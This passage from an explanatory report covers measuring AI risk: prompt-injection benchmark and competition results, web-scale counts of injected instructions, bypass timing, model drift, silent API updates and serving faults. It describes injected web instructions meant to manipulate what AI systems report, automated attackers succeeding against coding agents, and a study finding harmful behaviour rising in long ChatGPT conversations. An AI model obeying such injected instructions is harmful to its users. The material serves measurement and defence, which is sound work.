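Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attackers break each of two systems half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured attack success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. Rare successes are even harder to measure. If the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly accepts 1% of failures, the measured rate is about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten recorded successes are mistakes. Programmatic checks, such as searching the logs to see whether the agent sent the email, avoid much of this problem.

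A test can also count something harmless as an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that one study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly permissible.

### Prompt-injection results in 2026

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had 464 participants and a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan ran it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies, and employees of several of those companies co-wrote the paper, so the competition was only partly independent of the developers. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

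Participants could see the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results. Four of the five families of widely reusable attacks each came from one person. Counting all attackers equally will therefore give an inaccurate measure of the pressure on a model.

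Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results on 1,130 of these attacks in 28 scenarios. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The formula predicts 38% for Sol after 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have had some.

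In September 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 used an enlarged version of the benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Opus 5 scored 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for 15, about twice its July figures. Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% and 1.0%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2% for 15 attempts, and most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. The setup for Opus 5 had also changed since July, as classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests could now hand a request over to an older model.

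The September card also covers tests with other attackers. In the table, each percentage is a share of attempts, and the fraction shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions. In the browser test, a second classifier also blocks potentially dangerous actions.

| Setting and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Model | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
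|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 200 | Opus 5 | 2.68% (27/40) | 0.39% (11/40) |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 200 | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31/40) | 2.05% (18/40) |
| Coding, newer automated attacker | 200 | Opus 5 | 90.93% (40/40) | 18.21% (40/40) |
| Coding, newer automated attacker | 200 | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% (38/40) | 12.80% (36/40) |
| Computer use, automated attacker | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.18% (1/14) | 0.18% (1/14) |
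| Computer use, automated attacker | 200 | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2/14) | 0.07% (2/14) |
| Browser, professional testers' stored attacks | 10 | Opus 5 | 2.09% (7/110) | 0% (0/110) |
| Browser, professional testers' stored attacks | 10 | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10/110) | 0% (0/110) |

The results in the coding rows depend heavily on the attacker. Opus 5 faced the same 40 scenarios in both tests, but the attack success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan used an attacker it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls the second test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked. Anthropic also notes that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they attack, and that each further attempt increases the risk of detection.

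How much the probes help depends on whether success is measured per attempt or per scenario. Against the newer attacker, they cut the attack success rate per attempt on Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The probes would therefore be a large improvement for a company that expects a few opportunistic attempts, but would help little if a determined attacker tried 200 times.

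Fable 5.1's coding results partly reflect the behavior of another model. In the test with the older attacker, the cybersecurity classifier passed 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. Such handovers may also explain why Opus 5 did worse in September than in July, when the older attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and in 13 scenarios. Anthropic ran the July test without handovers, but in September Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. If handovers were the cause, a safeguard against one kind of misuse made the product more susceptible to a different attack. Customers need the attack success rate for the whole product, including handovers, which may differ greatly from the rate for the named model alone.

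Results also vary by task, so a single figure for a model can hide large differences. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, from the previous winter, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

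### When no attack succeeds

Zero successes in a test do not mean that p is zero. If p were 3%, a run of 100 independent attempts would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a result of zero has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 200 attempts without a success, the bound is 1.5%. This is weak reassurance, because an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at p = 1.5% is practically certain to succeed. A tester would need 30,000 failures in a row to bring the bound down to the 0.01% used earlier.

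The n in the formula has to count independent trials. In the July tests, Anthropic's strongest safeguards stopped every attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23%. But attempts at the same scenario have much in common, and counting each scenario as one trial raises the bound to 2.3%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew a bolder conclusion, though it also noted OpenAI's admission the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve the problem.

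A more serious limit is that the bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. If testers draw 1,000 attacks at random from a fixed collection, their result applies to that collection and may not hold for other attacks. For the browser tests in its September card, Anthropic tested newer models with attacks that came from testing Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who had spent the same effort on the newer models might have succeeded more often.

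In the coding results, the sampling error in Opus 5's 2.68% rate over 8,000 attempts is only about 0.35 percentage points either way, if the attempts were independent. The newer attacker's rate was 88 points higher. No calculation on the first 8,000 attempts could have predicted that difference, because the uncertainty was about the attacker, not the sample.

In the same tests, Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests from the newer attacker, and none of the attacks worked. Treating the requests as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the success rate (3/2,826). But they came from at most 40 scenarios, and counting scenarios instead of requests raises the bound to at least 7.5% (3/40). The requests may also have been easier to resist than the ones a classifier had passed to Opus 4.8.

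### Counting attacks in the field

To estimate λ, researchers have to find attacks outside the laboratory. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Most of the instructions followed a few recurring templates. Some people wrote them to disrupt AI systems or manipulate what those systems report about someone's reputation, while others wanted to protect their content from copying or to detect bots.

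Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 experiments on 13 models to see whether they would follow the instructions. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. As a rough estimate, an agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter an injected instruction about once every 100 days and, at 8% compliance, follow one about every three and a half years. A million such agents would follow nearly 800 a day.

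However, agents do not read pages at random, and attackers have a strong incentive to put instructions where agents will find them, such as in job applications to a company that screens candidates with AI. Failures would also cluster, because a model that follows one common template for these instructions is likely to follow it on many pages.

Google ran a similar search on an archive of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, mostly blogs, forums and comment sections, without social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google's post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, reports a 32% relative increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website authors, and few used advanced methods.

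These counts depend heavily on the detector. Google found that searching for known phrases mostly turned up harmless pages, many of them research papers and articles about prompt injection. This happens because real injections are rare. If 10,000 of a billion pages contain a real injection, a detector that finds 80% of them but wrongly flags one harmless page in 10,000 will flag 8,000 real injections and about 100,000 harmless pages. Google therefore used phrase matching only to select candidates and had a language model classify them, which reduces false alarms but adds the language model's own mistakes.

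Missed attacks are harder to correct for. The security company Forcepoint also searched for familiar phrases, according to Help Net Security. Such scans find careless and copied attacks more easily than original ones, so Google's results may understate how common advanced attacks are. Neither search covers private email or shared documents. The 32% increase applies only to recognisable injections on one part of the public web, and attacks on a given company's agent may have risen much more or not at all.

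Comparing the results of two detectors can show roughly how many attacks both miss. If one finds 600 attacks, another finds 400, and 200 appear on both lists, then the second detector has found a third of the first one's attacks. If it also finds a third of all attacks, there are about 1,200 in total, 400 of which neither detector has found. This assumes the detectors work independently. When both search for the same phrases, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

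A company's own logs are also biased, because the detector often misses successful attacks. If a bank blocks 990 attempts and discovers ten successful ones, its records show a success rate of 1%. If another 40 got through unnoticed, the true rate is nearly 5%. Label delay makes the most recent weeks look safest. The bank's countermeasures also affect the number of attempts, since closing an account after one suspicious payment prevents the attacker from making another 50 attempts from it.

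Catalogues of attacks do not measure how often attacks happen. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) builds on ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems that the research organisation MITRE maintains. ATLAS draws on real attacks and demonstrations by researchers. It helps security teams list possible attacks, but the number of entries for a technique does not show how often anyone uses it.

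### Time-to-bypass and response time

Companies that run spam and malware filters have dealt with adaptive attackers for more than twenty years, and they assume that someone will eventually get past any version of a filter. Google takes a similar view of prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a technical problem that one solves and moves on from. Under this assumption, a useful measure is the share of time during which attackers have an attack that works.

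*Time-to-bypass* is the time from the deployment of a model until someone finds an attack that gets past it. *Response time* is the time from then until the company deploys a fix. If attackers then start again on the new version, the model goes through a repeating cycle, protected for the first part and bypassed for the rest. Over many cycles, the share of time it spends bypassed is

response time / (time-to-bypass + response time)

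where both times are averages. With a time-to-bypass of 20 days and a response time of 5 days, the model stands bypassed for 5 days out of every 25, or 20% of the time. If the company responds in one day, the share falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. In the invented bank, where the fall in the catch rate cost an extra $180,000 a month, and supposing a bypass does the same damage, that would reduce the average monthly loss from $36,000 to about $8,600.

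Only the ratio of time-to-bypass to response time matters, so halving the response time helps as much as doubling the time-to-bypass. Halving the response time may well be easier, because it depends on the company's own staff and procedures, whereas doubling the time-to-bypass depends partly on what attackers do next.

The result depends heavily on when measurement starts. A bank that measures its response time from the first alarm might report one day. If the fraud ring had already been using the bypass for ten days while the bank waited for labels, the true response time is 11 days, and the model is bypassed for 11 days out of 31, or 35% of the time.

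Regular retraining can help before anybody notices an attack, but only if each new version removes the old weaknesses, so that attackers have to start again. If bypasses arrive at random with an average time-to-bypass of 20 days, attackers have about a 30% chance of finding one within a week and 78% within 30 days. Weekly retraining would therefore interrupt many attackers before they had found a bypass, and it would also end bypasses that the company had never discovered.

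Time-to-bypass depends on both pressure and susceptibility. If attempts are independent, it averages 1/(λ × p) days. For the fraud ring, with λ at 50 attempts a day and p at 0.1%, the average is 20 days. If half the fraudsters moved to an easier bank, leaving 25 attempts a day, the average would rise to 40 days without any improvement in the model.

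## Measuring how a model's error rate changes over time

A model's measured error rate can change because of attacks, shifts in customers' habits or suppliers' updates to their models. It also varies by chance from one sample to the next. Performance volatility covers only real changes in the error rate, so an analyst has to remove the chance variation first and then describe the pattern of the changes that remain.

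### Four patterns behind one average

Suppose four models each make errors on 5% of their cases over a year. The table shows each model's true error rate in each quarter and what its average would be next year if its pattern continues.

| Pattern | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average | Average next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gradual decline | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 5% | 9% |
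| Sudden break | 3% | 3% | 3% | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| Seasonal | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

A manager who sees only the 5% error rate would treat all four models alike, even though the declining and broken ones will make about twice as many errors next year and the seasonal one mostly requires extra staff every winter. Even the steady model's measured error rate will vary, because the manager estimates it from a sample, and samples differ by chance.

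Some changes in error rate take much longer to recognise than others. A jump from 3% to 11% shows up in the first week of labelled cases. A seasonal pattern takes at least two years of records to identify, since one bad winter looks the same as a fault that somebody repaired in the spring. A gradual rise is also slow to detect. An error rate that rises by 0.05 percentage points a week will be 2.6 points higher after a year. With 1,000 labelled cases a week, ten weeks of data give an estimate of the weekly rise that is accurate only to within about 0.15 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish the rise from no change. After 26 weeks the margin is below 0.04 points, which is small enough to detect it.

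### Taking out the sampling noise

If p is the average error rate and n is the number of cases checked in each period, then

observed variance between periods = real variance + p(1 − p)/n

A model's measured error rate varies from week to week by chance, even if its true error rate stays the same. With 1,000 cases a week and a 5% error rate, the variance due to chance is 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000, which gives a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. Subtracting this variance from the variance of the measured rates gives the variance of the true rate. If the measured weekly rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true rate has a standard deviation of √(1.5² − 0.69²), or about 1.33 points. Subtracting the standard deviations directly would give 0.81 points, which is wrong.

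The correction matters more in small samples. If the bank checked only 100 cases a week, noise alone would have a standard deviation of 2.18 points, and the observed figure for the same model would be about 2.55. Somebody comparing the two raw figures would conclude that the model had become much more volatile, when the bank had only checked fewer cases.

Estimates of real volatility are uncertain. With 12 weeks of data and an observed standard deviation of 1.5 points, the real standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.5 points, assuming weekly rates are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. A full year of data narrows the range to about 1.05 to 1.73 points. Sometimes the observed variance is smaller than the noise term, so the subtraction gives a negative number. Analysts then report zero, which means they could not detect any real movement with that much data.

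The formula also holds only if errors are independent. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from 200 customers with five payments each, and the model gets either all or none of a customer's payments right. The bank has only 200 independent cases, and the noise rises to 1.54 points. That is enough to explain all of the observed 1.5 points, so the 1.33 points of "real" volatility would be an artefact of counting payments instead of customers.

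### The worst period and the time above a limit

If every error does the same harm and the caseload is steady, two models with the same average error rate cause the same expected harm, even if one model's rate varies more. Volatility adds to the harm when harm rises faster than the number of errors. Suppose a bank's staff can correct up to 60 errors a week for $10 each, and each error beyond that costs $200. A model that makes 50 errors every week costs $500 a week. A model that alternates between 20 and 80 errors also averages 50, but it costs $200 one week and $4,600 the next, an average of $2,400.

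Averaging weekly error rates understates the overall error rate if the model errs more often in busier weeks. For example, if a model gets 4% of 1,000 cases wrong in a quiet week and 8% of 3,000 wrong in a busy one, the average of the two weekly rates is 6%, but the model got 7% of all cases wrong.

An analyst can describe such swings by the error rate in the worst period and the share of time the rate is above a limit. Suppose the limit is 7% and the real weekly rate follows a bell curve around 5%. With a standard deviation of 1.33 points, the rate exceeds the limit in about 6.6% of weeks, or three to four weeks a year. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it practically never does. An analyst who forgot to remove the noise and used 1.5 points would expect nearly five weeks a year.

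The number of weeks in which the measured error rate exceeds a limit is also sensitive to sampling noise. If the bank checks 1,000 cases a week, a model with a constant 5% error rate will appear to exceed a 6% limit in about 7% of weeks. The worst period's error rate is even more sensitive to noise, because it comes from the most extreme sample. For this model, the worst of 52 weeks would typically be around 6.6%. If the bank grouped the same cases by day, the worst day of the year would be around 11%. A worst-period figure therefore can't be interpreted without the length of the period and the number of cases in it.

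The bell curve describes breaks poorly. The model in the table whose error rate jumps to 11% stays above the limit for all 13 weeks of the last quarter. That may exhaust a budget or a team that could have coped with 13 scattered bad weeks.

### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, the best-known study of models left to run without retraining, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model, from a linear regression to a neural network, on 32 datasets. The models had to predict the weather in Basel, delays to patients' examinations at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. For each of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training the model on one year of data and testing it on data from a later date. They then divided the later mean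 squared error, a measure that penalises large misses heavily, by the error at the time of training.

Quality declined with age in 91% of the combinations. Some models got worse slowly, and others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In others, the typical error stayed reasonable but the gap between good and bad cases widened, which an average would have hidden. Models of flight delays and of hospital delays had errors that rose and fell over 365 days, although the underlying data had no visible seasonal pattern and the models usually predicted less than an hour ahead.

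The 91% figure measures how common ageing was, not how severe. It comes from only 32 datasets, 26 of which covered airports or stocks, so the 128 results overlap a good deal. It describes unmaintained models, which are the right comparison for deciding whether to retrain, but it overstates the risk of ageing for a model that its owner updates every month.

A fixed model has the same expected error for as long as the cases and the right answers come from the same distribution, so it ages only if the data change in some way. Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is separate from data drift, because on the same dataset one type of model stayed accurate for years while another failed. Their result shows that a measure of drift alone cannot predict how much accuracy a model will lose. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but subtler changes in its relation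 to the inputs could have remained.

A useful measure of risk is the probability that a model of a given age still has less than twice its original error. Adding up a model's monthly chances of being over an error limit gives the number of months it can be expected to spend over that limit. If a model has a 5% chance of being over the limit in its first month, 10% in its second and 20% in its third, its expected time over the limit for the quarter is 0.35 months.

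### Medical models in use

Hospitals have to measure changes with far fewer cases. Suppose a hospital sees 40 patients with sepsis a month and its model catches 60% of them. Chance alone gives the monthly catch rate a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so a month at 50% would not be unusual even if the model's underlying catch rate had not changed. The hospital would need 96 cases, or nearly two and a half months' worth, for a drop to 50% to equal two standard deviations.

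Large hospital groups can measure changes in error rate more reliably because they have more patient visits to study. The six-month Mass General Brigham study of Epic's second sepsis model covered enough visits for its finding of no drift to be good evidence against a sudden change in the error rate during that period. But the study did not include winter, when hospitals treat more flu and other respiratory infections, and it was too short to distinguish a seasonal effect from a slow decline. Because staff never saw the scores, the study also cannot show whether the measured error rate changes once clinicians start treating patients earlier in response to alerts.

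### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

Companies that use a language model through an API, the interface through which their software sends requests to the supplier's computers, often don't know when the supplier has changed the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's computer programs that passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

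*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the study found a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the decline in ability that many readers inferred. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite", so neither could tell primes from composites.

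The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, which answers part of the objection. The remaining disagreement is largely about which composite numbers to use. Narayanan and Kapoor removed any with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues kept even numbers and multiples of five, which the March version recognised as composite. The June version also stopped following an instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%.

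The objection is stronger for the programs. The June version added formatting marks that prevented its code from running on the testing site. After Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, the June version of GPT-4 scored 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version. With only 50 problems, that 18-point rise is just under two standard deviations if the two sets of results are independent. The corrected figures therefore rule out a large fall in coding ability but are weak evidence of an improvement.

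Both kinds of change count in a risk estimate. A company whose software runs the model's code without first removing the formatting marks would have seen nine programs in ten fail in June, regardless of the model's ability. The distinction matters for the repair because a programmer can remove the marks in a few minutes, while the customer may be unable to restore a lost ability.

Another result shows that a small change in average accuracy can hide larger changes in individual answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong while 4.0% went from wrong to right. A clinic that had tested the model on the cases it cared about could have found that the model now got some of them wrong.

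### Silent updates

OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions separately, so customers could in principle choose between them. More recent studies look for changes in models whose names stay the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular supplier, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words of the model's reply. They flagged a change when the difference in average probabilities from one day to the next was large compared with that endpoint's usual fluctuations.

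Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay fixed because anyone can download them. Rates ranged from 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure covers 6.9 endpoint-years, so its true rate could still be as high as 0.43, by the same reasoning as for attacks that never succeed. When the researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly.

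Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. They therefore searched for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply. Even a tiny change to the model tends to favour one of them, and replies that used to alternate between the two words settle on one. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

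Eight changes in that time is equivalent to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate, but three weeks of data from a different set of endpoints is too little to conclude that updates have become more frequent. Both methods also detect any change, including harmless ones. In one of the 37 cases, the words changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the system splits text into pieces.

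*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months as they predicted an electronic property of materials. The typical error deviated from its average by up to 9% for GPT-4, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. The 43% deviation came after the model behind the GPT-4o endpoint changed in November 2024, and measuring the error the day before would not have warned a customer of it.

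Changes over time can affect only part of a model's behaviour. In a test of moral judgments, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's bias halved between June and August under the same model name, while a related component stayed exactly the same. An overall bias score could have missed this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that found a larger change. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

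### Serving faults

A supplier can also make a model's output worse without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Meanwhile, a second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word.

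The routing error was hard to detect at first because it affected few requests. If a misrouted request had a 25% chance of a wrong answer and any other request had a 5% chance, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall error rate by only 0.16 percentage points. A tester would need to check about 74,000 answers before that rise reached two standard deviations. Misrouting 16% of requests would raise the error rate by 3.2 points, which a tester could detect with 1,000 answers, but only if they came from the hours when misrouting was that high.

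The average also doesn't show how unevenly misrouting affected users. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Once a person's message went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. On Amazon's cloud platform, misrouting of the same model peaked at 0.18% of requests, so a customer's exposure depended on where it bought access.

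Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, a month after it began. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems.

Users complained of declining quality again the next spring, this time because of changes to products built around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three of them:

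| Change | In effect (2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster replies, but users found them less intelligent |
| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition in sessions resumed after an hour's break |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

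Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic did not reproduce the problems at first in internal use or tests, and the instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of testing. Customers who used the API directly were unaffected. Anthropic had shortened the reasoning time deliberately, trading some quality for speed, and a customer who needed the quality would have had to notice the new default and change it back.

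Both accounts come from the supplier, the only party that can see how many requests went wrong, and a supplier that published nothing would look more stable than one that reported its failures. Chauvin and colleagues mention another cause, altered instructions, which reached the version of xAI's Grok that runs on the social network X three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

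Sometimes a model returns no answer. *Elevated errors across many models* (Claude Status, 2026) reports that around 10% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 failed for about two hours on 16 June 2026. A company that sends requests evenly around the clock would have had about 0.03% of that month's requests fail, while a company that sent all of them during those two hours would have had about 10% fail. Software can detect failed requests and send them again, but wrong answers are harder to catch because they look like any other answer.

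### Run-to-run variation

A language model can answer the same question differently even when nobody has changed anything. Most systems pick each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Chauvin and colleagues explain that some variation remains without this randomness, because a server processes many customers' requests together and the other requests in the batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

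Repeating a test on the same version shows how much of an apparent change is random variation between runs. Chen and colleagues gave the same opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed, so most of that change was real. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses a more thorough design, running each combination of model and prompt 20 or 30 times, including some runs at a temperature of zero.

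Tests repeated within an hour can still miss variation that depends on the time of day. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) cites growing evidence that a fixed model's performance varies with when it is queried, and notes that many studies assume it does not. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers can check for such variation by spreading their tests over the day and the week.

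The noise term p(1 − p)/n already includes run-to-run variation if the bank draws new cases each week, but it is too large if the bank repeats a fixed set of questions. Suppose a model always gets 40 out of 1,000 questions wrong and gets another 20 wrong half the time. Its average error rate is 5%, but only the 20 unstable questions can change the score, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points instead of the 0.69 implied by the formula. The bank can therefore detect a much smaller change by the supplier with a fixed set, provided it estimates the noise from repeated runs. It can't use a fixed set to detect a change in its customers, because the questions don't change with the live cases.

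## How changing conditions and attacks interact

A model can do tolerably well in separate tests of changed conditions and of attacks, but fail badly when both happen at once. Suppose a bank's model makes errors on 5% of cases under the tested conditions. The table also shows its error rate after the customers change, when fraudsters attack, and when they attack after the customers have changed.

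| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions | 5% | 12% |
| Changed conditions | 9% | 24% |

The change in customers adds 4 points and the attack adds 7, so somebody who had run only the two separate tests would expect 16% with both. The *interaction* is the difference between that and the actual rate:

interaction = E(both) − E(shift only) − E(attack only) + E(neither) = 24 − 9 − 12 + 5 = 8 points

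On 10,000 cases, those 8 points are 800 errors that neither test would have predicted.

Whether the two stresses interact depends on whether error rates are compared as ratios or in percentage points. The change in customers multiplies the error rate by 1.8 and the attack multiplies it by 2.4. Multiplying the original 5% by both gives 21.6%, close to the 24% error rate under both stresses, so an analyst comparing ratios could say that they hardly interact. But if every error does the same harm, expected harm rises with the number of errors, so percentage points are the right unit for a risk estimate.

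Interactions are also hard to measure, because the estimate combines the noise from all four error rates. With 1,000 cases in each cell, the estimated interaction in the example has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so 8 points is a clear finding. With 100 cases in each cell, the standard deviation is about 6.5 points, and the same result could easily be chance.

An interaction can be negative only because error rates can't exceed 100%. If a model's error rate rose from 5% to 60% under the shift alone and to 70% under the attack alone, adding the two increases to the baseline would predict 125%. The interaction would then be −25 points or lower, even if the model got every answer wrong when the shift and attack were combined.

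The harm also depends on how often attacks coincide with abnormal conditions. Suppose conditions are abnormal 20% of the time and attackers are active 20% of the time. If the timing is unrelated, the two overlap 4% of the time and the average error rate is about 7.5%. If attackers strike only when conditions are abnormal, the overlap rises to 20% and the average error rate to 8.8%. Attackers can have a good reason to time their attacks this way. For example, a fraud ring that reads about a bank's takeover could attack during the takeover, when conditions are abnormal.

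### More cases within an attacker's reach

A shift can interact with an attack by moving cases closer to the *decision boundary*, the score at which the model's answer changes. Suppose the bank's model flags payments that score 50 or more, and a fraud ring can disguise a payment by changing the amount or the hour, which lowers its score by up to 10 points. The ring can therefore get any fraud that scores between 50 and 60 past the model. Under the tested conditions, 10% of frauds score below 50 and 8% are in that range, so the model misses 10% without the disguise and 18% with it. After the takeover, 16% score below 50 and 20% are in that range, so the model misses 16% without the disguise and 36% with it. The interaction is 12 percentage points, which equals the increase in the share of frauds that score between 50 and 60.

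The interaction can also be negative. If the takeover had left only 3% of frauds within reach, it would have been −5 points. The bank has to look at how the scores are distributed near the boundary to determine the sign, because the fall in accuracy alone isn't enough.

Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, suggests that this kind of bunching makes credit models easier to attack in bad times, but does not test this explanation. The study groups loans made by the online lender Lending Club in 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing. The calm group has a VIX below 15 (166,027 loans) and the stress group has a VIX above 20 (100,976 loans). Baviskar trained a separate model on each group to predict which borrowers would default, then attacked each model on 2,000 loans.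 The attack, *projected gradient descent*, changes the inputs in ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error, up to a fixed limit.

In the paper's main result, the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks defaulters above other borrowers, fell 1.97 times as far in the stressed group. The paper's other measures do not all show the same pattern.

| Measure | Calm, before and after attack | Stress, before and after attack | Interaction |
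|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from a perfect AUC | 0 → 4.46 points | 0 → 8.77 points | +4.3 points |
| Error rate | 0.15% → 40.60% | 0.30% → 38.45% | −2.3 points |
| Defaults missed at the median threshold | 0.9% → 2.3% | 1.6% → 5.8% | about +3 points |
| Predicted loss per loan | $157 → $491 | $162 → $482 | −$14 |

Measured by error rate, the attack did slightly more damage in calm periods. Baviskar reports a near-threefold amplification in missed defaults, but that ratio comes from about 15 additional missed defaults in one group and five in the other. The reported miss rate is also hard to reconcile with one of the thresholds, which Baviskar describes as flagging the riskiest 10% of loans. When 17.4% of borrowers default, a model that flags only 10% must miss at least 42% of the defaults, yet the paper reports 2.9%.

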